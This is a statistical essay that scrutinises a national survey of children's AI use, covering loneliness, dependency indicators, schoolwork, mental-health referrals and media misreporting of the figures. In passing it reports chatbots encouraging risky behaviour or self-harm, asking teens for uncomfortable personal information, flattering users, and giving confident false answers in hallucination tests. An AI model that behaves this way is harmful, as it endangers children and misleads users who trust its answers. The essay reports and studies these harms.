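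Black AI users are more likely than White users to have asked AI about their future, but 84% of Black children would ask an adult about it first, compared with 75% of White children. 68% of Black children would also go to an adult first about their feelings, a significantly higher share than in any other group.

The question is hypothetical, though. A child who would like to ask a parent "if given the choice" may still ask ChatGPT because the parent is asleep or the problem involves the parent. Children may also have chosen "a trusted adult" because adults hope to hear it, especially since some answered with a parent nearby. The survey is good evidence that children value advice from people, but weaker evidence of whom they ask first.

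### The "before adults" headlines

Several news outlets made the chatbot minority sound like the norm. The full headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Many kids turn to AI before adults for help with homework* extends the claim to "health and personal problems". "Many" is defensible for homework, at 23%, and even 5% of American children in this age range is nearly 2 million. But for personal problems, about 11 times as many children would start with an adult as with a chatbot, and six times as many would start with a friend.

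Prothero's headline in Education Week limits the claim to homework, and the article's first sentence gives the proportion as "nearly a quarter". Local News Matters (2026) reported that children "increasingly" turn to AI before adults, but the survey was the first in its series and cannot show a trend. Hoodline (2026) made the strongest claim, with a headline about San Francisco children who "ditch adults" for chatbots, although the survey was national and Common Sense Media published no figures for the city.

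Gallagher (2026), in *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, makes a smaller error by describing the 12% who would ask a chatbot first about health as a share of AI users. The 12% is a share of all children, and the share among users could be up to 14%.

The organisation's staff and advisers were more careful on this point. In *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, Zimmermann reports both the 73% who would choose an adult and the 12% who would choose a chatbot. Nesi told readers that children are "still much more likely" to take a health question to an adult.

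### Things that "wasn't okay" covers

SSRS asked the 823 chatbot users whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something they felt "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Overall, 17% said yes, and about half of those said it had happened more than once. The share who said yes was 16% at ages 9 to 12, 13% at 13 to 15 and 21% at 16 to 17.

In the conclusion to its report, Common Sense Media describes this group as "one in six children". But the figure is one in six chatbot users, who make up about two-thirds of children, so the share of all children is closer to one in nine, which is still more than 4 million.

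Nobody knows what these children saw, because the question could cover sexual content, encouragement to self-harm or a swear word in a story. It also leaves out anything harmful that a child did not recognise as wrong, such as bad medical advice in a friendly tone.

Asking about specific harms produces a much higher figure. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 3,500 teenagers aged 13 to 17, which found that 47% had experienced at least one potentially harmful interaction with AI. 32% said a chatbot had asked them for uncomfortable personal information, 17% that it had told them something false about themselves and 15% that it had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. People shown a list of harms remember incidents they would otherwise forget. The list also includes experiences that a teenager might find unpleasant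 without thinking them unsuitable for a certain age. Both results can be right, and the census's 17% is best read as the share of chatbot users who remember something and judged it inappropriate themselves.

Of the children who reported such an incident, 33% told a trusted adult the last time it happened, 53% did not, and the rest preferred not to say. This group had only about 140 children, so the true share who told an adult could be anywhere from about 23% to 43%. Common Sense Media's statement that "most" never told an adult is probably right, but the margin of error around the 53% extends below half.

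The survey does not show why they kept quiet. Some may have feared losing their phones, while others may have shrugged the incident off. The 33% would include both a 17-year-old who ignored a crude joke from a chatbot and had little need to report it, and a 10-year-old who read instructions for self-harm and needed to tell someone.

### Referrals to mental health support

Of the children who have discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support, compared with 24% of all chatbot users.

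The 61% who got no referral is not a failure rate, because some of those children may not have needed one. SSRS did not ask how serious the problem was or whether the child wanted help. Suppose that 20 of every 100 children who discussed their feelings had problems serious enough for a counsellor or a crisis line. The 39 who got a referral from the chatbots could include all 20 of those children or none of them.

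The answers also do not show whether a referral came when the child described a problem, or whether the child followed it up. Some children may have forgotten a helpline number at the bottom of a long reply. About 16% of all children were chatbot users who had received a referral, and about 12% had both received one and discussed their feelings with AI, so roughly a quarter of those who received a referral had never used AI to talk about feelings.

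Common Sense Media uses loneliness as a rough indicator of which children need help. Among lonely children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 48% reported a referral, which the organisation calls "lower than ideal for kids who are struggling". But loneliness is a poor substitute for asking about need directly, since many lonely children do not require treatment and some children in crisis are not lonely.

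A better approach is to ask about need directly. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) did this in a school survey in England, reported in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. They asked students what kinds of mental health support they had used in the past year, including AI, and then whether they would have liked more. Of the 662 students who had used AI for support, 63.2% wanted additional help. Students who had ever self-harmed had about twice the odds of wanting it, after adjustment for other characteristics. If SSRS added a question like this to the next census, Common Sense Media could report how many children who wanted help had received a referral.

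### The value and the cost of privacy

People who see some good in these conversations tend to argue first that chatbots spare teenagers embarrassment. In *For better or worse, young people are turning to AI chatbots* (Hetter, 2026), Leana Wen, an emergency physician and former health commissioner of Baltimore, points out that chatbots answer at once, at any hour, and do not seem to judge. Wen says typing a question may be easier for a teenager too embarrassed to approach a parent or counsellor. In Scary Mommy's *1 In 5 Teens Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health Advice*, Desmond Patton, a professor of psychiatry at Penn Medicine, also thinks teenagers use chatbots to make sense of their emotions without feeling exposed. Patton does not take this to mean they no longer want human connection, and the first-choice answers in the census support that view.

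Children who tell a chatbot things they keep from their parents are still sharing them with the company that runs it. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media and a co-author of the census, told Prothero that confiding in AI is "like giving your diary to AI and hoping for the best". Robb worries that personal details may become training data and resurface in ways the child cannot foresee.

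Common Sense Media's larger worry is that if teenagers take questions about health or dating to a chatbot, parents and teachers may not learn what those teenagers are struggling with or which skills they need to cope. The strongest figures on secrecy come from McBain and colleagues, who found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor, while 28.0% had told a friend. Jonathan Cantor, who co-wrote the study, said this makes it "especially important for adults to start conversations" about chatbots, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

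But young people who hide their chatbot use may still tell someone about the problem itself. About 30% of those in the study who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had also talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. Only 16.4% had told any trusted adult about the chatbot, so at least one in eight must have talked to a physician about their mental health without telling any trusted adult about the chatbot. McBain and colleagues know of no comparable figure for how often young people tell their parents about care from a human professional, so it is hard to say whether 63.3% is unusually high.

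Teenagers' secrecy about the chatbot matters when its advice is wrong, because a doctor cannot correct advice they have not heard. Lecturing teenagers about secrecy may not help. In GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni describes their silence as "a calculation about what adults would do". If he is right, parents who react calmly will probably hear more than parents who threaten to take the phone away.

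Wen warns that chatbots can be wrong, that they may agree with a distorted belief when they should challenge it, and that a teenager who finds them comforting may put off getting professional help. Common Sense Media goes further and rates the use of general chatbots for mental health support an "unacceptable risk" for teenagers. Tests have found both good and bad replies. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, concluded that chatbots could be a supportive source of information on eating and weight but needed to improve.

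Most young people who turn to AI for support say it is helpful, though the share depends on the answers a survey offers. In the study by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it helpful, but most of them chose "somewhat helpful" and only 25.0% chose "very helpful". In the English survey, which offered "neither helpful nor unhelpful" as a middle answer, 55.9% called AI support helpful and 12.8% called it unhelpful. Neither result shows that anyone got better. McBain and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have approved of the advice because chatbots tend to flatter their users.

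A well-designed chatbot might do the most good on questions about the body and sex, since these are embarrassing to ask and many have factual answers. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Bodies, Bots, and the Talks Kids Need* calls research on chatbots for sexual health education promising. It also cautions that the large commercial chatbots, which children mostly use, were not built with the same priorities.

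Practising conversations is the personal use least like replacing people with AI, because the user usually plans to talk to someone afterwards. Wen mentions rehearsing a difficult conversation and preparing questions for a therapist as possible benefits. The census recorded that young people practise conversations with AI, but not whether they went on to have them.

The remaining argument for chatbots is that they are easy to access, since they cost little or nothing and have no waiting list. *Unmet Need for Mental Health Services Among High School Students*, a study of a 2025 US survey, suggests that they might lower barriers of cost, access and stigma, but notes that they lack scientific validation, safety protocols and regulatory oversight. The income gap in the census is consistent with children turning to AI when other help is hard to get. It could also arise because poorer children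 have more problems to discuss, or because their parents supervise their devices differently.

In a study of schools in England, Okechukwu and colleagues found that 92.1% of the 662 students who had used AI for mental health support had also used some other kind, and 46.1% had used formal services. This suggests that chatbots were not mainly filling in for missing care. Wen's concern about delay is most serious for the 52 students who had relied on AI alone. The schools were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and chose to take part, so the result may not hold for American children, who face a different health system.

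## Loneliness, unhappiness and signs of dependence in the census

Children who use AI often are more likely to feel lonely than children who seldom or never use it. Common Sense Media reports that 54% of daily users feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users, and 33% of children who use AI less than once a month or not at all. These figures cover the use of any kind of AI, including search summaries.

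The 21-point gap between daily users and the rare or non-users is too large to be due to chance. With about 290 children in one group and 325 in the other, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points, so the true gap is probably between 11 and 31 points. Daily, weekly and monthly users differ from one another by at most 10 points, which chance alone could produce in groups of this size. It is safer to conclude that children who use AI at least monthly are lonelier than the rest (about 48% against 33%).

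"At least some of the time" also groups children who always feel lonely with those who feel lonely now and then. Common Sense Media does not give the wording of the loneliness question or report how many daily users are often lonely, which would be a better guide to how many are in trouble.

### A percentage turned round

In the census, 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time. Nesi reverses this figure in a newsletter about the census, where a list of facts about lonely children starts with "54% use AI daily". About 29% of lonely children use AI daily. The report does not give that number, but readers can calculate it from the size of each group and the share of it that is lonely.

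| How often children use AI | Share of all children | Lonely within the group | Lonely members as a share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 24% | 54% | 13.0% |
| Weekly | 28% | 47% | 13.2% |
| Monthly | 21% | 44% | 9.2% |
| Less often or never | 27% | 33% | 8.9% |
| All | 100% | 44% | 44.3% |

Children who are lonely and use AI daily make up 13.0% of all children, and lonely children make up 44.3%, so 29% of lonely children use AI daily (13.0 / 44.3). Among children who are hardly ever or never lonely, 20% do (11.0 / 55.7). Lonely children are therefore about one and a half times as likely as others to use AI daily, though most lonely children do not use it daily.

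The figure of 54% for daily AI use among lonely children must be wrong. At that rate, lonely daily users would make up 24% of all children (0.54 × 44.3%). Daily users of any kind make up 24% of all children, so every one of them would have to be lonely.

The mistake is easy to make because the next two figures in Nesi's list, on practising conversations and discussing feelings, really are shares of lonely AI users.

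### Slightly less happy

SSRS also asked children to rate how happy they were with their lives from 0 to 10. Daily AI users averaged 7.9, and children who never use AI averaged 8.5. Among daily users, 41% gave a rating of 9 or 10, compared with 54% of never-users.

Common Sense Media rightly calls these differences modest, since more than 80% of daily users rated their happiness at 7 or higher. The comparison is also less reliable than the one for loneliness because it omits children who use AI less than once a month, leaving a comparison group of about 170 children who never use it. The 13-point gap in top ratings is barely larger than its margin of error. The report gives no averages for weekly, monthly or occasional users, so readers cannot tell whether happiness falls steadily as use rises.

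### What lonely children use AI for

Lonely children differ from others in both how often they use AI and what they use it for. Among AI users who feel lonely at least some of the time, 45% have discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. The lonelier group is also more likely to have used AI to practise conversations or social skills (46% compared with 36%).

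Difficulty making friends goes with a similar pattern:

| How hard it is to make friends | Have discussed feelings with AI | Have practised conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very or pretty hard | 48% | 47% |
| A little hard | 41% | 42% |
| Not at all hard | 31% | 37% |

Children who are seldom lonely are the larger group, and they make up nearly half of the AI users who have discussed their feelings with AI. The shares of AI users above therefore do not mean that mainly lonely children talk to AI about their feelings.

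Unhappy children are also more willing to turn to a chatbot before a person. Of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower, 16% would go to a chatbot first about their feelings, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. The share is 14% among children who often feel lonely, 7% among those who feel lonely some of the time and 3% among the rest. Even in the unhappiest group, most children would start with a person. Fewer than one child in five gave a rating of 6 or lower, so the unhappy children who would choose a chatbot first are at most about 3% of all children, or about a million. They may also be the children who most need someone who can help.

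### Which comes first

Loneliness could lead children to use AI. A child with nobody to sit with at lunch may try a chatbot, and lonely children's greater use of AI for emotional purposes fits this explanation well.

AI could also make children lonelier by taking up time they would otherwise spend with friends, and Common Sense Media suggests that relying too much on AI might displace "healthy coping skills". But the differences in loneliness are not largest where the differences in use are largest, as we would expect if this were the main explanation. Monthly users are 11 points lonelier than rare and non-users, although a few search summaries a month are very unlikely to lose a child a friend. Daily users use AI far more than monthly users but are only 10 points lonelier. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern suggests that something other than time spent with AI explains part of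 the gap.

Age could explain why daily AI users are lonelier. Teens use AI more than tweens do, and if they are also lonelier, daily users would be lonelier on average even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Common Sense Media did not adjust the loneliness figures for age or report them by age.

The published figures limit how much age could explain. Teens are about 68% of daily users and 44% of rare and non-users, a difference of 24 percentage points. If teens were 20 points more likely than tweens to be lonely, age would account for about 5 points of the 21-point gap in loneliness (0.24 × 20). Age could explain the whole gap only if teens were about 86 points more likely to be lonely, which is impossible when 44% of all children are lonely. Age is no better as a full explanation for the difference in happiness. Tweens are about 61% of never-users and 32% of daily users, so they would have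 to rate their lives about two points higher than teens do to produce the whole 0.6-point difference.

Other possible explanations are harder to check. Children who spend many hours alone with a phone have more time to use AI and perhaps more reason to feel lonely. Depression, trouble at home or a recent change of school could also increase both AI use and loneliness. The report has no figures on children's total screen time or mental health, and it does not break loneliness down by family income, though it has figures on income. An analyst with the individual answers could at least compare daily and rare users of the same age, sex and income, but the report does not include this comparison.

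The census states that one survey cannot settle the direction of the link between loneliness and AI use, and that other factors may contribute to both. Prothero repeated this warning in Education Week. Common Sense Media's press release described "troubling associations" that "warrant urgent attention", but did not mention that AI might not be the cause.

### Three signs of dependency

SSRS asked children who use AI three questions that the report treats as indicators of dependency. It asked how hard it would be for them to stop using AI for a month, and whether they agreed with two statements, one about homework and one about feeling understood.

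| Answer that counts as a sign of dependency | Share giving it | Share among the most frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| A month without AI would be very or somewhat hard | 20% of AI users | 42% of daily users |
| Homework is difficult to start or complete without AI | 16% of those who use AI for schoolwork | 28% of those who use it for schoolwork daily |
| AI sometimes understands me better than most people do | 11% of AI users | 19% of daily users |

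For the two statements, Common Sense Media counted even "somewhat agree" as an indicator. It then added up each child's indicators. Of AI users, 29% have at least one (17% have one, 8% have two and 4% have all three). That equals about 25% of all children with at least one and 3% with all three. Among AI users, the share with at least one rises from 25% at ages 9 to 12 to 36% at ages 16 and 17, and is 52% among daily users. It is also higher in families with incomes below $50,000 (34%) than in those with $100,000 or more (22%), a difference marked as significant in the supplementary tables.

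The question about a month without AI contributes most to the total. Among AI users, 20% expect that to be hard, and about another 9% qualify only through their answers about homework or feeling understood. Most of the 20% chose the milder answer. Only 4% of AI users, and 11% of daily users, expect a month without AI to be "very hard".

The authors measured dependency because of the findings of a 2023 Common Sense Media study of smartphone use. More than two-thirds of the 11- to 17-year-olds in that study found it difficult to stop using technology once they had started, or used it to escape bad feelings. Almost one in five often felt restless or irritated when they could not get online. The authors wanted to know how far the same was true of AI. They were also concerned that children are still forming habits and skills, and that adults need to decide what children should learn to do without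 a machine. Zimmermann, a co-author, repeats this concern in an article on the results.

Both are reasonable grounds for asking, and the report modestly describes the count as done "for descriptive purposes". In its less careful conclusion, Common Sense Media writes that daily users show signs of dependency "or a worry that they simply can't answer questions" without AI, but none of the three questions asked about worry. SSRS did ask AI users whether they usually try to solve a question themselves before turning to AI, and 77% agreed, as did 65% of daily users. The press release adds that signs of dependency "are emerging", but this was the first survey, so there are no earlier results to compare.

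In Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Technology 2022* (2022), 54% of American teenagers said it would be hard to give up social media, compared with the 20% of AI users in the census who would find a month without AI hard. The comparison is rough because the questions and age ranges differ, and giving something up sounds more final than stopping for a month. Still, children in early 2026 seem to have depended less on AI than teenagers did on social media four years earlier.

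### Missing a useful tool

A child who says it would be "somewhat hard" to go a month without AI may simply mean that AI is useful. Many people would find it hard to go a month without a car or a washing machine, and nobody would call them clinically dependent. The census also counts search summaries, Grammarly and the AI in school apps as AI. A child who took the question literally might answer "somewhat hard" because it is difficult to avoid summaries when searching Google, or because a teacher had set work in one of those apps.

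In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies of "problematic AI use", Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what researchers label dependence may be "adaptive delegation", in which people hand routine mental work to AI as they do to calculators and search engines. In their view, use becomes a problem when it brings impairment, loss of control or distress. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, go further and question the idea of ChatGPT addiction itself, because they see too little evidence that users suffer harm or impairment.

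Questionnaires built to detect problematic use ask about such harm directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, tested one on 19,484 Chinese pupils who had used generative AI. The pupils were in Grades 4 to 9 and had an average age of 12, so they make a fair comparison with the children in the census. They rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 4. The statements covered:

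- trying and failing to cut down
- sore eyes or aching muscles from long use
- losing sleep
- doing worse at school or work
- distress at a sudden restriction
- discomfort after a period without AI
- spending more and more time on it, in two versions

Only the items on distress and discomfort resemble the census question about a month without AI, and those items are about feelings, while the census question is about difficulty. The report includes no results from SSRS questions about lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down. On the census question, a 14-year-old who chats with a bot until two in the morning but thinks a month without it would be "not too hard" would not count as showing a sign of dependency, while a classmate who sleeps well but would miss Grammarly might. People can also misjudge how hard a habit is to break until they try, so the 20% could be too low as well as too high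 as a measure of dependence.

In the Chinese study, 7.2% of the pupils fell into a group with high scores, while 37.8% had the lowest possible score. The 29% in the census is based on a far easier test, one affirmative answer out of three, so the two figures do not show that American children are four times as dependent. The 7.2% is also not a rate of addiction, because a statistical procedure sorted pupils by how similar their answers were, and Wang and colleagues had no clinical assessment to check the groups against. They warn that the score separating the high group from the others is not a diagnostic cut-off, and that frequent use for schoolwork is not in itself a problem.

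The homework question comes closest to the kind of impairment these researchers look for, because it concerns something a child has trouble doing. Dagnino and colleagues describe one experiment in which students who had worked with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding once they lost access to it. But answers to the homework question cannot show whether a child lost a skill or never had it. A child who says homework is hard without AI may have found it hard before AI arrived, and children who struggle at school use AI for schoolwork more often.

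Whether a child agrees that AI "understands me better than most people do" depends as much on the people in the child's life as on the AI. Of AI users who find it very or pretty hard to make friends, 22% agreed, compared with 8% of those who find it not at all hard. A child who feels misunderstood by classmates could agree after a few pleasant conversations, without using AI much or needing it. Because the statement partly measures loneliness, it will account for part of any link between loneliness and the dependency count.

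The press release correctly reports that a quarter of the children who have discussed their feelings with AI agreed with this statement, and the answer matters most in this group. Only 3% of AI users who have never discussed their feelings with it agreed. However, the quarter who agreed make up about 8% of all children.

### Adding unlike things together

The three indicators correspond roughly to three kinds of problem that Dagnino and colleagues identified in their review of the research: compulsive use, reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional attachment. Covering all three in a seven-minute survey was sensible, but adding them up is harder to defend, because a child who needs help with essays and a child who feels that only a chatbot understands them both score one. The review criticises several academic scales for combining such different problems in a single number.

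The LLM-D12 is a scale that separately measures two kinds of dependency on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. As printed in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), it gives one score for "instrumental dependency", with items such as feeling less confident about decisions without AI, and another for "relationship dependency". *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports that people who used AI several times a day had higher instrumental scores than people who used it less than daily, but their relationship scores did not differ. In the census, by contrast, daily users were more likely than AI users in general to feel that AI understands them. Publishing every indicator by age and frequency of use, instead of relying on the total, would let readers see which kind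 of dependency is growing.

The academic scales are not a settled standard for judging the census. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, counts at least seven of them, each supported by only a few studies. Most borrow their criteria from research on other addictions, and not all of those criteria apply to AI use. The developers of one scale left out tolerance, the need for ever larger amounts, according to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*. Even long-established questionnaires on social media are disputed, as the title of *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) shows.

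Three short questions cannot establish whether children are dependent on AI, but they are useful as a baseline. If later surveys with the same wording find that the share of AI users who find homework hard without AI has risen from 16% to 30%, that will be worth knowing whether or not it is called dependence. For now, the 4% of users with all three indicators is a better estimate of how many may have a problem than the 29% with at least one, though it represents only about 40 children in the sample.

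### Nesi's view: AI as an amplifier

Nesi believes the results on loneliness and schoolwork follow the same pattern, in which children who were already vulnerable are the most likely to have difficulty with AI, as they were with earlier technologies. She thinks AI amplifies existing problems rather than merely reflecting them. A child who has always struggled at school, for example, now has a tempting shortcut available all day, and may fall further behind the more they use it. Nesi concludes that the design of AI tools matters, because they could amplify learning instead.

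The census is consistent both with the view that AI amplifies children's existing problems and with the view that it only reflects them. Even if AI only reflected those problems, lonely children would still use it more for their feelings, and children without friends would still be more likely to say that it understands them. If AI amplified the problems, then among children who start out equally lonely, heavy users should become lonelier than the others. Testing that requires measuring the same children more than once. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, says in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that preliminary data on chatbot use and mental health suggest the link may run both ways, with distressed children seeking out AI and then perhaps feeling worse as a result.

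## Schoolwork, knowledge of AI and what adults have told children

About 41% of all children in the census use AI for schoolwork at least once a week, and 18% do so daily. Among AI users, the figures are 48% and 21%. Use for schoolwork rises steeply with age, as does the share of children who would ask a chatbot for help before asking a person.

| Age | AI users who use it for schoolwork weekly or more | AI users who use it for schoolwork daily | All children who would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork |
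|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| 13–15 | 50% | 24% | 25% |
| 16–17 | 60% | 30% | 38% |
| All | 48% | 21% | 23% |

Boys are more likely than girls to choose a chatbot first for schoolwork (27% against 19%), and Common Sense Media marks this difference as significant. But boys and girls who use AI are equally likely to have used it for schoolwork. Family income makes almost no difference to whether children choose a chatbot first.

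Among AI users, 55% of Latino children, 53% of Black children and 44% of White children use AI for schoolwork at least weekly. The daily shares are 29%, 23% and 17%. Only the gaps between Latino and White users are statistically significant. Among all children, the weekly shares are closer, at about 45%, 46% and 39%. Latino children are also less likely than White children to say they would take a schoolwork question to an adult first (51% against 62%). Perhaps fewer of them have an adult nearby who can help, but SSRS did not ask why.

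### Children who find schoolwork hard

AI users who struggle at school use AI for schoolwork more often than those who do not. SSRS asked about four kinds of difficulty:

| Task | Weekly AI use for schoolwork if the task is very or pretty hard | Weekly AI use for schoolwork if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying focused on assignments | 56% | 45% |
| Keeping at something challenging | 55% | 45% |
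| Learning maths | 55% | 46% |
| Writing essays | 53% | 46% |

The chart for the first row gives its base as all 1,204 children, but the row's figures must be shares of AI users. Only 41% of all children use AI for schoolwork weekly, and an overall average cannot be lower than the figures for both groups that make it up.

The percentages imply that between a quarter and a third of AI users have trouble focusing, so the margin of error for the focus gap is about nine points. The gaps for focus and persistence are probably real. Those for maths and essays are small enough to be due to chance, though all four are in the same direction. Even so, roughly two-thirds of the children who use AI weekly for schoolwork do not have trouble focusing.

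The pattern shows which children use AI, but not how AI affects their learning. SSRS collected no grades or test scores. Children who struggle may turn to AI for help, or they may struggle partly because AI has been doing their practice for them. Older pupils also have harder work and use AI more, and Common Sense Media did not adjust for age. In the report's conclusion, Common Sense Media asks whether AI is replacing practice for the children who need practice most. The census cannot answer this because it measured how often children use AI for schoolwork, not what they ask it to do. Weekly users can include both children who ask for explanations of long division and children who hand in essays written by a chatbot.

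### Getting answers and getting help

A second survey has more detail on what teens do with AI. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) between 30 April and 14 May 2026. It found that 70% use AI for schoolwork. Of those, 63% get answers from it in at least one of three ways:

- 35% get an answer and improve it using what they know
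- 31% get an answer and rewrite it to sound like them
- 25% get an answer and use it unchanged

A larger share, 77%, use AI for help without getting a direct answer. They ask for ideas on how to start (45%), check a finished answer (43%) or get feedback on something they wrote themselves (40%). The 63% and the 77% add up to 140%, so at least 40% of these teens do both. About one in six of all teens use an answer unchanged.

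Common Sense Media announced the results in a press release headed *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). The release's figure of "nearly two-thirds" depends on counting teens who correct the AI's answer, which takes some critical thinking. The report is more balanced. It argues that even those teens have skipped the work of reaching an answer on their own, but also says the data do not support "a simple story" of teens wanting AI to do their work for them.

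Among teens who use AI for schoolwork, 66% say it helps them understand the work, 39% feel they are missing out on learning when they use it for assignments, and 38% say they come up with fewer ideas of their own. Steyer nonetheless said in the release that students understand "AI threatens learning". None of the teens' answers is good evidence of learning, since a clear explanation can leave a pupil feeling that they understand something they could not do alone.

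Experiments are a better guide to how AI affects learning. Common Sense Media cites one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which found that a general-purpose chatbot could harm high school students' learning, while a version designed to tutor gave better results. It also cites Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), who found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. If the type of tool matters this much, it is worrying that 68% of teens who use AI for schoolwork use general tools such as ChatGPT, while 14% use AI tutors such as Khanmigo.

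For some children who struggle, AI may be a learning aid rather than a shortcut. NORC asked teens whether they had adjusted an AI tool to their learning needs, for example to read text aloud or take notes. Of those with a formal plan for special education or classroom accommodations, 44% had, compared with 34% of those without one. The difference could be due to chance, but Common Sense Media reasonably warns that a blanket ban on AI could take useful tools away from these students.

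### Three statements about AI

SSRS tested what children know about AI by asking whether three statements were true or false. Children could also say they did not know.

| Statement | Answer counted as correct | Correct | Incorrect | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots might use what you tell them for training | True | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| AI can tell true things from false ones | False | 35% | 42% | 23% |
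| AI is responsible for the things it says | False | 32% | 40% | 28% |

Many of the correct answers were tentative. Only 24% of children said the training statement was "definitely" true, and only 10% said it was "definitely" false that AI can tell true from false.

Children's confidence in their knowledge of AI was a poor predictor of whether they answered correctly. About one child in five (21%) claimed to know "a lot" about how AI works; among daily users, 40% did. Only 37% of the children who claimed to know a lot gave the expected answer about truth, and 38% gave it about responsibility. Boys were more likely than girls to claim a lot of knowledge (25% against 15%) but no more likely to answer correctly.

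In the census, 42% of children thought AI can tell true from false, and 23% said they did not know. Common Sense Media summarised the results as "Most kids overestimate what AI can do", but these figures show a majority only if the two groups are combined, and not knowing what AI can do is different from overestimating it.

Acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a survey states, could also have widened the gap between 71% and 35%. The training statement was true and the other two were false, so a child who agreed with all three would get only the training statement right, without knowing anything about AI. Testing a true and a false version of each statement would show how large this effect is.

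### Can AI tell true from false?

Common Sense Media says its correct answers "reflect the current consensus" on AI, but it cites no source for this. The statement that chatbots "might" use what children tell them for training is easy to defend because of the word "might". The statement about whether AI can tell true from false is harder to grade, because the fair answer depends on the model and the task.

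Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. The version described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has 3,000 factual questions and scores accuracy separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it did not know. The lowest rate in the firm's *All evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. The results for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the highest-scoring models, imply a rate of roughly 70%.

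A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an overall score of 43, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 24% wrongly and declined to answer about 9%. That means it gave wrong answers to roughly seven in ten of the questions it didn't get right, but to only about a quarter of all the questions. The best overall score in early November was 54, on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

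The best models do much better on easy questions. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* measures the share of these questions that a model answers correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4%, which means that even that model got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once.

Early in 2026, researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested AI models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, gave false information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Search mostly stopped the model from inventing sources, but was less effective at stopping the model from attributing claims to real sources that did not support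 them. A child checking a link could easily miss that kind of error.

A 10-year-old who has seen a chatbot correct a false statement about dinosaurs therefore has some reason to answer "true", while a 17-year-old who has caught one inventing a quotation has good reason to answer "false". Robb, who co-wrote the census report, told Prothero that students should at least know that AI does not understand whether its answers are accurate and that it often gets things wrong. The second point is more useful to a child and easier to test. Every model in these tests can sound sure and still be wrong.

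### Is AI responsible for what it says?

The statement about responsibility is only partly about facts. If "responsible" means legally answerable, "false" is the right answer, because a chatbot cannot pay damages or be punished, so legal responsibility has to fall on a person or a company. But a child may mean that the AI produced the words, as a storm is responsible for a broken fence, or that AI ought to be careful about what it tells people, which is a moral opinion many adults would share.

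The 40% who answered "true" could include all of these children. Some may believe that a chatbot will be held accountable for its mistakes, which could make them too trusting. Common Sense Media writes in its conclusion that many children trust AI to "always be right and moral", but no statement in the survey asked whether AI is always right or whether it is moral. The survey would have shown what children think about accountability if it had asked who should put things right when a chatbot gives harmful advice, with the company, the user and the chatbot as possible answers.

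### Talks with parents

A parent or guardian has talked to 56% of children about using AI safely, and 44% have not had that conversation. Prothero reported this backwards in Education Week, writing that 56% had parents who had not spoken to them about it.

Children who use AI are more likely to have had the talk than those who don't (59% against 36%). Some parents probably raise the subject after they notice their child using AI, while others may both introduce the tool and warn about it. Among children who use AI, 41%, or about 13 million, have not had the talk. Among daily users, 34% have not. Age makes little difference, with 53% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 57% of teens having had it.

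Black children are the most likely to have had a safety talk, at 69%, compared with 56% of White children and 51% of Latino children. The share is higher in families with incomes below $50,000 (60%) than in those with incomes of $100,000 or more (50%). Common Sense Media marks both differences as significant in its supplementary tables but does not discuss them in the main text. These differences count against the idea that poorer children use AI more for personal matters because their parents pay less attention to it.

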